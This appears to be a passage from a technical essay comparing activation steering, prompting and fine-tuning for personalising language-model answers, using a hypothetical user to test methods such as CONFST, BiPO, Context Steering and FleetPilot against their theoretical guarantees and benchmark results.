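Here y₊ is the wanted answer, y₋ the unwanted one, p the probability without steering and p_v the probability with it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. When v is zero, steering has no effect, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the vector raises the log-probability of the wanted answer by 2 and lowers that of the unwanted one by 1, the bracket is 3 and the loss falls to 0.55. In about half of the training steps, BiPO reverses both the vector and the preference, so that subtracting the finished vector has the opposite effect to adding it.

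Cao and colleagues trained on between 307 and 642 pairs of answers for each trait, going through them 20 times with Llama 2. In batches of four, the largest set takes about 3,200 updates, each of which requires backpropagation through the layers above the vector. The steering method, BiPO, is therefore not optimisation-free, although it trains only 4,096 numbers.

In return, BiPO changed the model's written answers more than vectors computed from averages did. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4 rated the power-seeking in Llama 2's answers at 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. The vectors also worked on two other models fine-tuned from Llama 2, so a company may not have to remake them after every small update. But the "personas" in these tests were traits such as seeking power or wealth, not the tastes of real people. Ines's sixty ratings would supply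 far less data, and they don't come in pairs.

Sharma and Trivedi timed several methods on the same tasks. Compared with the mean difference, COLD-Kernel took about 20% less time, COLD-FD took about 40% more, and training a BiPO-style vector took about twice as long. The times varied widely between tasks. Training the vector also involved only two passes over the examples, so BiPO with 20 passes would take longer.

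A further group of methods leaves the activations alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. *Context Steering*, by He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), runs the model twice for each token, once with information about the user in the prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

new score = (1 + λ) log p(with) − λ log p(without)

Suppose the model is choosing between "because" and "then" in a recipe. With Ines's profile in the prompt, the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent. Without it, both are 50 per cent. At λ = 0, the profile has its normal effect. At λ = 1, the probability of "because" rises to 69 per cent, and at λ = −1, the profile has no effect. Changing λ therefore adjusts the strength of the profile's effect, which prompting alone can't do. This needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computation for each answer.

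| Method | What it trains | Backpropagation through the language model | Optimisation-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, including PALRS | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Context Steering | Nothing | None | Yes |
| CONFST | A small classifier outside the model | None | Yes |
| COLD-Steer | Nothing | Once per example | Borderline |
| BiPO | The steering vector | Thousands of times | No |
| LoRA | An adapter | At every training step | No |

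### What an engineer still sets by hand

A method that avoids gradients can still take a lot of work to set up. With CONFST, for example, an engineer has to choose six settings, including the threshold β and the strength α.

Song and colleagues list the strengths they used but give no rule for finding them. The strengths ranged from 6 to 24 for topics and emotions, and from 10 to 100 for styles. Some of this variation arises because a short vector needs a larger multiplier than a long one. The strength also varies by model, and for conciseness it was 10 in Mistral and 100 in Gemma.

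Vector length cannot explain the settings for the test that combined a news topic with conciseness. All four combinations ran on Mistral and used the same threshold for conciseness:

| Topic | Threshold for the topic | Strength of the topic vector | Threshold for "short" | Strength of the "short" vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World news | 0.35 | 10 | 0.98 | 20 |
| Sports | 0.50 | 10 | 0.98 | 3 |
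| Business | 0.45 | 10 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Science and technology | 0.55 | 10 | 0.98 | 1 |

The steering strength for "short" was twenty times as high for world news as for science and technology. A user who likes short answers would therefore need a different setting for each subject, and someone would have to find those settings. Testing every combination of five strengths and four thresholds on ten questions would mean producing and judging 200 answers per user.

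Steering's need for manually chosen settings is no reason to prefer fine-tuning, which has settings of its own, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. But it weakens the contrast Song and colleagues draw, because steering replaces an automatic search for good weights with a manual search for good settings. That exchange is worthwhile when thousands of people can share a vector and its settings, but less so when each user needs their own.

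### Who supplies the instruction

"No explicit instruction" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, Ines doesn't have to type what she wants. In the broad sense, nobody has to put her preference into words, including the people who label the data and the engineers who build the system. CONFST meets the narrow definition, but the experiments with it don't show that it meets the broad one.

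Song and colleagues built style vectors from annotators' scores of answers for verbosity and humour, so someone else had already put those qualities into words.

Song and colleagues use "no explicit instruction" narrowly, to mean that the user does not have to supply the contrast, even if someone else does. They count activation addition as needing an explicit instruction, but not inference-time intervention, although the latter relies on thousands of labelled answers.

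CONFST also needs a list of candidate preferences, because its classifier can recognise only those on the list. Song and colleagues tested adding to the list by generating texts about films to represent a new user alongside the four news categories. This user was again a clearly labelled category.

With real people, each user would be a candidate. In Mistral, a window of four tokens has 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers, and the classifier needs a weight for each number for every user. For a million users, it would need 16.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the language model has. A company could avoid this by comparing each user with a small sample of others. But if it used half of Ines's sixty exchanges for training, it would still have to fit her 16,384 weights with only thirty examples of her own.

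Prompting does not require an instruction either, since software can use retrieved exchanges or a profile it has written itself. In one comparison, Song and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two example texts and no description of the preference. The examples worked better and more reliably than their simplified version of activation addition, but not as well as CONFST. GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019, so this is weak evidence about how well current models learn from examples.

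Steering and prompting can therefore both use either explicit or implicit preferences. Ines could make her preference explicit by typing an instruction or by moving a slider that controls a steering vector. Software could also infer her preference and apply it with either a prompt or a vector.

### Directions built from what people dislike

In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) tried to match each user's tolerance for toxic language by building a direction for each user, without asking for a description of what that user wanted. The thesis used PRISM, a dataset in which people from varied backgrounds rated and chose between answers from language models.

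Diaconescu began with four steering vectors, for toxicity, attacks on identity, profanity and threats. Each was a mean difference between preferred and rejected answers. A user's personal vector was a weighted sum of the four:

v(u) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

The thesis compares two ways to get the weights. One starts from the user's ratings. It counts an answer with a rating of 20 out of 100 as a dislike of 0.8, and an answer with a rating of 90 as a dislike of 0.1. An automatic tool scores each answer for profanity and the other three qualities. If the disliked answer has a profanity score of 0.5 and the other has 0.1, the user's raw weight for profanity is

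(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.46

The method then rescales the four weights so that they add up to 1.

Under this calculation, a user who gave both answers 50 would still get a raw weight of 0.30 for profanity, although the ratings show no objection to it. Because the weights must add up to 1, someone who barely minds any of the four qualities can get the same vector as someone who strongly minds them all. The weights are also never negative, so the method cannot reverse a direction for a user who prefers the opposite.

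The other method fits a statistical model to 26,762 choices and gives each user a position in a space of preferences. It allows negative weights, so positive and negative parts can partly cancel, and some users ended up with vectors so short that steering hardly affected their answers. Fitting the statistical model takes optimisation, though not through the language model, so "training-free" in the title has the same limits as "optimisation-free" does for CONFST.

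Diaconescu then tested whether steering raised the probability of a user's preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. It did in 59.9 per cent of 197 cases with the weights from ratings and 55.3 per cent with the weights from choices, against 50 per cent by chance. The personal vectors did better than a single vector shared by all users, but the difference was within sampling error. The thesis therefore shows that ratings can produce a personal vector without any instruction, but not that a personal vector works better than a shared one.

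### When the history misleads

A history shows what a person has done, and software has to guess which parts of it to continue. Four cases are especially difficult.

Topic and style often occur together, so a CONFST vector for Ines might capture cooking instead of length. Song and colleagues did not face this problem, because they took topics from one dataset and styles from another. An engineer could group the texts by topic before comparing their lengths, but would first have to suspect that length mattered, and so would in effect be supplying the instruction.

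Tastes can also differ by task. Separate vectors for work and cooking would suit Ines until she asked for something that could belong to either group, such as a recipe for an office party or the cost per head of a dinner menu. A history of sixty exchanges may contain no similar case, but asking Ines would settle which vector to use.

Suppose Ines writes blunt emails and wants to become more tactful. A style vector from her old emails would make every draft blunter. Reversing the vector might help, but it would also reverse everything else about her style, and she would have to tell the system to do it. Edits are better evidence of what she wants than finished emails. If she often asked the assistant to soften a draft, UPSHIFT could learn the direction of those changes, but if she has only just decided to change, her history contains no sign of it.

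The last case is a correct inference that the user doesn't welcome. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user with a low income who says "I want to treat myself!" and asks for a restaurant. Without steering, the chatbot might suggest a Michelin-starred one. With a vector for low prices, it would suggest one at the upper end of her usual range. The paper presents this as a benefit, and it may often be one. But she might be offended to learn that the chatbot had judged what she could afford, or she might have saved up for a Michelin-starred meal.

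They also argue that steering is good for privacy because vectors and strengths contain no personally identifiable data. This is only partly convincing. A strength of −75 on a scale from budget to luxury reveals something about a person's finances once a company stores it with her account. A CONFST vector may reveal more, because its classifier learns whatever distinguishes one user from the rest, which could include signs of illness, religion or nationality. Software can leave health out of a written profile, as Claude's memory does by default, but a list of 4,096 numbers has no separate entry for health that could be deleted.

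### What users said about control

*Steerable Chatbots* is one of the few studies to let people use steering themselves. Bo and colleagues built three chatbots on Gemma 2 9B, and each controlled the strength of a vector in a different way:

- **SELECT** had a slider from −100 to 100, for example from budget to luxury, which the user could move at any time.
- **CALIBRATE** showed the user pairs of answers before the conversation and narrowed down the strength from two or three choices.
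- **LEARN** changed the strength in the background when the user complained, and displayed the current value. "Too expensive" moved it towards budget.

Bo and colleagues built the vectors from example answers rather than from users' histories. GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 answers for each end of a scale, and the researchers trained classifiers to tell the two ends apart. The researchers therefore chose what each vector meant, and the users or the software only decided how much of it to apply.

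Fourteen people from the United States and Canada used all three chatbots and an ordinary one without steering to look for gifts, holiday plans, restaurants and recipes. They rated their preferences from 1 to 10 beforehand, so Bo and colleagues could check how well the answers matched them. The correlation was 0.59 for CALIBRATE, 0.46 for SELECT, 0.26 for LEARN and 0.11 for the ordinary chatbot. Bo and colleagues call the ordinary chatbot a relatively weak baseline because it didn't help people describe their preferences. It also had no profile or memory to draw on.

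The participants did not rate any of the steered chatbots significantly higher than the ordinary one for satisfaction, control or how likely they were to use it again, but they did expect the steered ones to remember their preferences better. On likelihood of reuse, six participants favoured SELECT, five LEARN, three CALIBRATE and none the ordinary chatbot. With 14 people, this is only a rough indication.

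In interviews, participants disagreed about how much control they wanted. One who liked the slider called feeling in control "extremely important". Another preferred LEARN because it let them "just dump my thoughts" and leave the rest to the model. Still, several people wanted to change what LEARN had inferred. One wanted to adjust the strength it had learned, another said users should be able to edit what a chatbot knows about them, and a third wanted to stop a false inference "in its tracks".

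They also disagreed about whether they liked seeing the inference. One participant liked watching the model adjust, while another ignored the percentage because it was too much information. A third said the display "felt judgy". The numbers were not always clear, and one person pointed out that the chatbot and the user might understand a word on the slider differently. That person preferred CALIBRATE because it asked questions instead. Some wanted limits on personalisation. One wanted it "for certain things, but not others", and kept work separate from private life, as Ines would.

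CALIBRATE also inferred one participant's preference wrongly. It set a strength of −75, strongly towards budget gifts, when the participant wanted something more luxurious. The participant had to keep asking for "reputable or designer options" during the conversation.

Asking worked in that case partly because of the model. Before the study, Bo and colleagues tested whether a sentence in the prompt could shift the answers of five steered models. The sentence had a significant effect on the budget-to-luxury scale only in Gemma 2 9B, so they chose that model for the study. With another model, the participant might have found it harder to overcome a wrong vector by typing a request.

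Leaving a preference like Ines's unstated saves little effort, because she could describe it in one sentence and would need to do so only once. It saves more effort when a preference has no obvious name, or when someone has never noticed a pattern in her own ratings. But the user then can't read what the system has inferred and correct it, which matters most in the four difficult cases above.

There are options between Ines describing everything and the software inferring everything. CALIBRATE asks her to choose between answers, without describing her preferences. Software could also infer a preference from her history, show it to her in a sentence and let her edit it before it takes effect. This would be fairly easy with SteerX, which calculates the steering from a readable description, so correcting the description would also change the steering. With CONFST, an engineer could attach the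 label "prefers short answers" to her vector, but editing the label would not change the vector.

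## What each approach guarantees

Song and colleagues' fourth premise is that theory can guarantee the performance of steering. Such a guarantee is a theorem, which proves that a result follows whenever certain conditions hold. By contrast, StyleVector's improved scores on six writing tasks are a good reason to expect an improvement on a seventh, but they don't guarantee one. A theorem rules out failure only where its conditions hold, so its value to Ines depends on whether anyone can check those conditions in her case.

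Several of the theorems use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a model's outputs are from an ideal. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the ideal distribution, of how much higher their log-probability is under the ideal than under the model. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly, and large when the model rarely produces what the ideal often does. Suppose the ideal for Ines is a long cooking answer 90 per cent of the time, but the model gives one only half the time:

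0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

If the model gave a long answer only 10 per cent of the time, the divergence would be 1.76.

### Fine-tuning: the best model for a given reward

When developers fine-tune a model with a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β is the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the model that does this best:

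π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the original model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each question, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the trained model and π*. Training can't change log Z(x), and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the trained model equals π*.

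Suppose the original model gives Ines a short cooking answer 80 per cent of the time and a long one 20 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for long and 0 for short. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of the long answer by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65 per cent. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 40 per cent, and with β = 0.1 it rises to more than 99.9 per cent.

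The optimum can't have a lower average reward than the original model, because the original model incurs no penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum's divergence from the original can't exceed 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty. This limits how much the model can change, but even a small change can be harmful.

The result holds for any reward function, including a wrong one. If the reward comes from pooled ratings, the optimal model gives Ines what the raters prefer as a group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites evidence that a different penalty, based on the χ² divergence, handles uncertainty about the reward better. The derivation also assumes that the new model can represent any distribution, which a model tuned with a rank-8 adapter can't, and it doesn't show that gradient descent will reach the optimum.

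DPO, the fine-tuning method that La Cava and Tagarelli compared with steering, uses the same formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers can solve it for the reward, substitute the result into a model of how people choose between two answers, and train the language model directly on those choices. DPO assumes that people choose as that model of choice predicts, and it needs pairs of answers, which Ines's ratings don't supply. OPPU trains its personal adapters with no reward and no penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

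### Prompting: examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a theory of how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They imagined that every training document comes from a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how the text continues. To predict such text well, a model has to work out the concept. Given a prompt, its prediction is then

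P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over all concepts. This is Bayesian inference: each example makes some concepts more probable and others less, until the concept that the examples share dominates the sum.

Their main theorem concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. The model's most likely answer becomes the right one, provided that:

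- the training text really has this structure, with each concept generating text through a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that emit tokens), and the language model reproduces its distribution exactly;
- the concept behind the examples is one of those in the training text;
- the separator between examples doesn't strongly suggest a wrong concept, and examples start roughly as text after a separator does in training;
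- no token or change of hidden state is impossible under the right concept;
- each example contains more evidence against every wrong concept than the unnatural joins between examples can cancel.

The last condition matters most for a short history. Suppose each example contains 0.5 units of evidence against a wrong concept, and the joins between examples can cancel 0.3. The weight of the wrong concept relative to the right one then falls roughly as exp(−0.2n) over n examples, to 0.14 after 10 and 0.00005 after 50. If the joins could cancel 0.6, the theorem would give no guarantee. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. When two concepts are too similar to tell apart, Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

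The theory was tested by training small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted, and learning from examples failed when the prompts came from concepts outside the training text. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, and in some settings a few examples gave lower accuracy than none.

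For Ines, the concept would have to be something like "brief about work, thorough about cooking". A large model has probably seen similar patterns, but nobody can check this against the theorem's definition of a concept. The theorem also doesn't specify how many examples are enough, so it guarantees nothing about five retrieved exchanges. It doesn't cover a written instruction or profile either.

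Later theory relaxes some of the conditions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an error bound of log(N)/τ for text from a mixture of N transformers, where τ is the length of the context. With N = 1,000 and 500 tokens, the bound is about 0.014. But real language models may not be Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property means that the learner's predictions shouldn't drift, on average, when it reads data generated from those predictions.

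### Song and colleagues' two claims

Song and colleagues adapted this Bayesian framework to steering. In their notation, θ is a preference the user might have, θ* is the true one, and P(θ | v) is the probability of θ given the steering vector v. They write the steered model's output distribution as P(y | v; X), meaning the probability of output y given the vector and the prompt X. The ideal is P(y | θ*; X), the output of a model that knows the preference. They make three assumptions:

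1. **The history is informative.** As the history behind v grows, P(θ* | v) approaches 1.
2. **A rival direction is biased.** Another vector, w, makes some wrong preference θ′ more probable than every other preference, by a factor of c.
3. **The preferences differ in practice.** The KL divergence between the outputs for θ* and those for θ′ is at least δ.

In Ines's case, θ* might be "long cooking answers" and θ′ "short answers everywhere". Claim 1 is that v gives outputs closer to the ideal than w does, as long as v makes every wrong preference at most ε times as probable as the true one, and

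(number of possible outputs) × ε + 1 / (c × least probability) < δ

The least probability is that of the least likely output under θ′.

With four possible outputs, ε = 0.05, δ = 1 and a minimum probability of 0.05, the first term is 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the second, so c must exceed 25. This condition is plausible for a small multiple-choice test.

The condition is far harder to meet with a real vocabulary. GPT-2 XL, one of the models in the CONFST experiments, chooses each token from about 50,000. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the least likely token has a probability of at most 1/50,000. With δ = 1, c must therefore exceed 50,000 and ε must be under 0.00002. Most vocabularies contain tokens far less likely than that, which pushes c higher. If an "output" is a whole answer instead of one token, c becomes astronomically large.

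The condition on c also applies to the rival direction, so Claim 1 compares a direction that is almost certainly right with one that points overwhelmingly to a wrong preference. The claim doesn't help an engineer choose between CONFST and a plain average, because both of those directions are roughly right.

### A simpler bound and a gap in the proof

A much better bound follows from the same framework. The proof treats the steered output as a mixture of the outputs for each preference, weighted by P(θ | v). The mixture therefore gives every output at least P(θ* | v) times its ideal probability. The ratio inside the KL divergence can then never exceed 1/P(θ* | v), so

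KL(ideal ‖ steered) ≤ −log P(θ* | v)

Whatever the size of the vocabulary, the divergence is at most 0.105 if the vector makes the true preference 90 per cent probable, and at most 0.010 if the probability is 99 per cent.

The published proof also has a gap. It adds up the contributions of all the wrong preferences and takes the total to be at most ε because each ratio is at most ε. With K candidate preferences, K − 1 are wrong, so the total can reach (K − 1)ε. The step holds in general only when there are two candidates. The proof also uses 1/c where the safe bound is (K − 1)/c. With a hundred wrong preferences and 50,000 tokens, the required c rises from 50,000 to 5 million.

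With many preferences, Claim 1 can be false. Suppose an answer is either short or long, and the true preference gives a short answer a probability of 0.9, the rival's favourite gives it 0.3, and each of 100 other preferences gives it 0.01. Let ε = 0.1 and c = 100. The left side of the condition is 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, well below the divergence of 0.79 between the first two preferences, so the claim should apply. But together the other 100 preferences outweigh the true preference, which has a probability of only 9 per cent under v. The good direction produces a short answer 9 per cent of the time and the biased one 16 per cent. Their divergences from the ideal are 1.82 and 1.35, so the biased direction is closer.

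This matters because Song and colleagues present handling many preferences as an advantage of CONFST. The simpler bound avoids the problem because it uses the probability of the true preference rather than the ratio of that probability to each wrong preference's.

Under Claim 2, the steered model has the same most likely output as the ideal model if the ideal model's probability for that output exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin Δ. The claim doesn't give a value for Δ, but we can derive one from the mixture. If p is P(θ* | v), the wrong preferences can add at most 1 − p to the runner-up's probability, so a margin above (1 − p)/p is enough. At p = 0.9 this is 0.11. An ideal model that gives "because" a probability of 0.5 and "then" 0.3 meets this threshold, but probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 are too close. Once p falls to 0.5, no margin is large enough. Whole answers seldom have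 a probability close to 0.11, so the claim is useful for single tokens at most.

### Conditioning on a vector and adding it

The main weakness is an assumption outside the proofs. P(y | v; X) describes a model that conditions its output on v as a fact about the user, whereas CONFST adds αv to a few activations. Song and colleagues assume that the two are equivalent but never show it.

The claims include neither the steering strength α nor the layer. They would therefore guarantee the same closeness to the ideal at α = 0, where steering has no effect, as at α = 10. The proofs rely only on v carrying information about θ, so they would work equally well if v were a written profile or an adapter.

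CONFST guarantees that its classifier classifies v as Ines's, because with this type of classifier the average of any stretches that pass the threshold also passes it. The guarantee doesn't extend to the language model, which is separate from the classifier and receives h + αv rather than v alone.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost never gives a model the same activations as a prompt would. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a mean-difference vector at every token moves the model's activations, with probability 1, to a point that no prompt reaches. Even a vector designed to match some prompt's activation at one token will fail to match at the next. The theorem assumes smooth arithmetic inside the model and initial weights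 drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A steered model can still write the same answer as a prompted one, since different activations can lead to the same words.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, come closest to connecting steering with Bayesian inference. They assume that the model represents a concept as a direction, and that a simple classifier can read the probability of the concept from the activation. Adding m times that direction then shifts the log-odds of the concept by a fixed amount, am:

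log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−s)

Here b reflects how likely the concept was initially, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and the last term is the evidence from those examples, which grows more slowly than N. Steering thus acts like a change in the model's prior belief. If a short answer starts with a 10 per cent chance and a is 1.1, then m = 2 raises the chance to about 50 per cent and m = 4 raises it to about 90 per cent.

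Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and s to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of questions about personality and beliefs. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, but this figure comes from averages over many prompts and from concepts with only two sides. The formula broke down at high strengths, usually held in only a few layers, and failed in some models, including one where steering had no clear effect. The formula also makes the result depend on m, which is missing from Song and colleagues' claims.

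### What theory says about strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of α in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has reproduced the data perfectly. For a mean-difference vector, the paper proves that the probability of the target concept always rises with α, along an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then decline. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier, so there may be a range of strengths at which the target is prominent and the model still has a varied choice of words. Where the peaks fall depends on the prompt, which suggests that one fixed α won't suit every question Ines asks.

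They also prove that steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the steering strength α is near zero, the extra error grows with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples the error. This counts less against steering than it seems to, because the theorem assumes a model that predicts its data perfectly, and any change to such a model, including fine-tuning, makes it worse. The extra error also matters less for Ines, who doesn't want average text.

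Another result from Taimeskhanov and colleagues applies to real transformers. If an engineer steers every token and keeps raising the steering strength α, the output probabilities approach a limit that depends only on the steering vector v, not on the question. In tests on eleven models, the S-shaped curve mostly appeared, although some models began to output punctuation at certain strengths. The researchers recommend finding the strength at which the output collapses and searching below it, so an engineer still has to search for α by hand, but over a smaller range.

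### When a contrast isolates a preference

All of this takes for granted that v represents the user's preference. Du and colleagues state what would have to be true for that. To build a vector, FleetPilot takes an old question and its recorded answer and runs them through the model twice, once with relevant items from the user's history and once with items from other people's. It then subtracts the second average activation from the first. Each activation is modelled as a sum of three parts:

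activation = question and answer + preference + everything else

The question and answer are the same both times, so their effects cancel. If everything else is also equal on average, the expected difference equals the effect of the preference.

Suppose the part of one number in the activation that reflects preference is 0.8 with Ines's history and 0.1 with a stranger's. If the remaining parts are equal, the contrast is 0.7, which is correct. But her relevant history is about cooking, and the stranger's may be about car insurance. If that difference in topic adds 0.4, the contrast becomes 1.1, and more than a third of it comes from topic rather than preference. Averaging over more exchanges wouldn't help, because the error goes in the same direction every time, but taking the other histories from people who also ask about cooking would help.

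Du and colleagues call this "a conditional identification statement, not a guarantee", and name topic, length, factual content and position in the text as things that could invalidate it. When the added vector is small, the output scores change nearly in proportion to its size, with an error that grows with the square of that size. They note that this doesn't make the model linear for larger vectors or ensure that stronger steering produces more of the preference. But they also write in the same paper that added vectors pass through later layers "without nonlinear distortion", which their approximation doesn't support.

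Successful steering doesn't show what a vector represents, either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use the same approximation to prove that if the later layers ignore some direction, adding any amount of it to v leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors work equally well. In two models, they added random vectors at right angles to v and found negligible differences on average for traits such as formality and politeness. In one case, two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions had similar effects on sentiment, though that could also mean that neither had much effect. Still, if a vector shortens Ines's answers, we can't conclude that it is the model's representation of what she wants.

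### Steering with feedback

The strongest formal result for steering so far comes from control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) treats the layers of a model as successive moments in time. At each layer, the method measures how strongly the activation points along v, compares this with a target and corrects the difference. It sets the size of each correction by taking into account how later layers will pass it on.

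Suppose the target for brevity is 2. If the activation is at 0.5, the method adds a correction proportional to the missing 1.5. If it is already at 2, the method adds nothing. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount in both cases.

The method plans its corrections using a linear approximation of each layer, a table showing how small changes to the layer's input affect its output. Calculating new tables for every prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues checked whether the tables for different prompts are similar. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity of their dominant parts, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers. In the middle layers it was around 0.5, even for prompts about the same subject. The approximation is therefore weaker in the middle of the model, where many steering methods work best.

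Skifstad and colleagues prove that the gap between the target and the actual value at any layer is at most the sum of what remains of the initial gap, the mismatch between the planned path and the model's real behaviour, and the curvature that the linear tables leave out. If the corrections shrink errors faster than the layers create them, the bound gets smaller from layer to layer. The proof needs a limit on each layer's curvature. They estimated these limits from samples, and the resulting bound held at every layer in ten test runs. But a sample can miss the worst case, so for a real model the bound depends partly on measurement and not on proof alone.

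Unlike Claims 1 and 2, this result describes the operation the computer performs, including its strength and the layers where it is applied. But it bounds a number inside the model. Skifstad and colleagues found that the relation between the target and how often a concept appeared in the text varied by concept, so even hitting a target of "brevity = 2" exactly wouldn't guarantee Ines a 90-word answer.

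### The guarantees compared

The fourth premise gives no reason to prefer steering, because fine-tuning and prompting have theorems too, and Song and colleagues' claims would apply to any method that used the history in the ideal way. No theorem covers every step from Ines's sixty ratings to a suitable answer.

| Approach | What the theory assumes | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
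| Fine-tuning with a reward and a KL penalty | The reward is right for this user, the model can take any form, and training reaches the optimum | The best balance between reward and change, with no loss of average reward | How to learn one person's reward from a short history, and how close an adapter gets to the optimum |
| Prompting with examples (Xie and colleagues) | Training text comes from hidden concepts that include the user's, the model reproduces it exactly, and the examples are informative enough | The right most likely answer as the number of examples grows without limit | How many examples are enough, and whether real models behave this way |
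| Steering as conditioning (Song and colleagues) | The vector identifies the preference, and adding it has the same effect as knowing it | A divergence from the ideal of at most −log P(θ* \| v), by the simpler bound | Whether adding αv has that effect, and at what strength and layer |
| Steering with feedback (Skifstad and colleagues) | Each layer is smooth, with a known limit on its curvature | A bounded gap between the target and the actual value inside the model | Whether the direction represents the preference, and what text results |

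## Fine-tuning, prompting and steering measured on the same tasks

Choosing the best approach for Ines depends on experiments, and these seem to disagree. In studies of personalisation, researchers give a model one person's past texts and measure how closely its output resembles what that person actually wrote. Steering usually does best on this measure. In studies of control, researchers name something the output should contain, then measure how clearly it appears and what else changes. Other methods rarely do better than a well-written prompt on these tests.

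Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of task and from the prompts that each group used for comparison.

### FleetPilot: a new direction for each request

FleetPilot, which Du and colleagues published in October 2026, stores a separate direction for each past exchange and combines the relevant ones for each new request. Each direction comes from contrasting the user's history with other people's, as explained earlier. Both sides of the contrast contain the same recorded answer, so the direction can't simply reflect the difference between human and machine writing, as a StyleVector direction can.

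In each layer of the model, a feed-forward network follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. FleetPilot records one direction after each of these two parts, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A new request goes through four steps:

1. A small search network compares the request with the stored exchanges and picks the most similar ones.
2. FleetPilot averages their attention directions into s₁ and their feed-forward directions into s₂.
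3. At the chosen layer, it adds αs₁ to the activation after attention.
4. The feed-forward network processes this changed activation, and FleetPilot adds βs₂ to the network's output.

A question about soup would mostly retrieve Ines's cooking exchanges, which keeps her two opposite preferences apart. An engineer would first have to remove the answers she disliked, because FleetPilot does not use ratings.

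FleetPilot also puts retrieved items from the user's history into the prompt. When α and β are both zero, it is the same as prompting with examples.

Du and colleagues tested it on 200 users per dataset, with three tasks: writing news headlines, writing academic abstracts, and choosing the right web function for a user's request. They scored the texts with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the output shares with what the user wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning and other steering methods also had examples in their prompts.

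| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Web actions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.1432 | 0.3503 | 0.6017 |
| Best result from examples in the prompt | 0.1665 | 0.3771 | 0.8415 |
| OPPU (one adapter per user) | 0.1779 | 0.3848 | 0.8394 |
| StyleVector (mean difference) | 0.1694 | 0.3790 | 0.8137 |
| FleetPilot | 0.1816 | 0.3990 | 0.8566 |

FleetPilot came first in every column, but by small margins. If the generated and real headlines both have ten words, its lead over OPPU is one extra shared word in about 27 headlines, and its lead over prompting is one extra shared word in about seven. On web actions, it got 1.5 more requests right in every hundred than prompting with three examples.

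Most of the improvement came from the text in the prompt. Three examples raised web accuracy from 60 to 84 per cent, and steering added the remaining 1.5 percentage points. Examples alone achieved about 60 per cent of FleetPilot's total gain over the model without personal data for headlines, and about 55 per cent for abstracts.

Choosing directions for each request seems to help. StyleVector, which applies one fixed vector per user, did worse on web actions than the best prompting method, even though its prompt also included examples. The evidence for using two directions per layer is weaker. Using both improved the headlines and abstracts, but on web actions the attention direction alone scored 0.8588, slightly higher than the full method.

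In the abstract-writing test with only about six items per user, FleetPilot scored 0.3920, against 0.3827 for StyleVector and 0.3764 for OPPU. With about 59 items, roughly as many as Ines has, it scored 0.3974. FleetPilot therefore needs little data, although with six items other methods slightly beat it on the other two overlap measures. Du and colleagues didn't include plain prompting in this test, even though six short items fit easily into a prompt.

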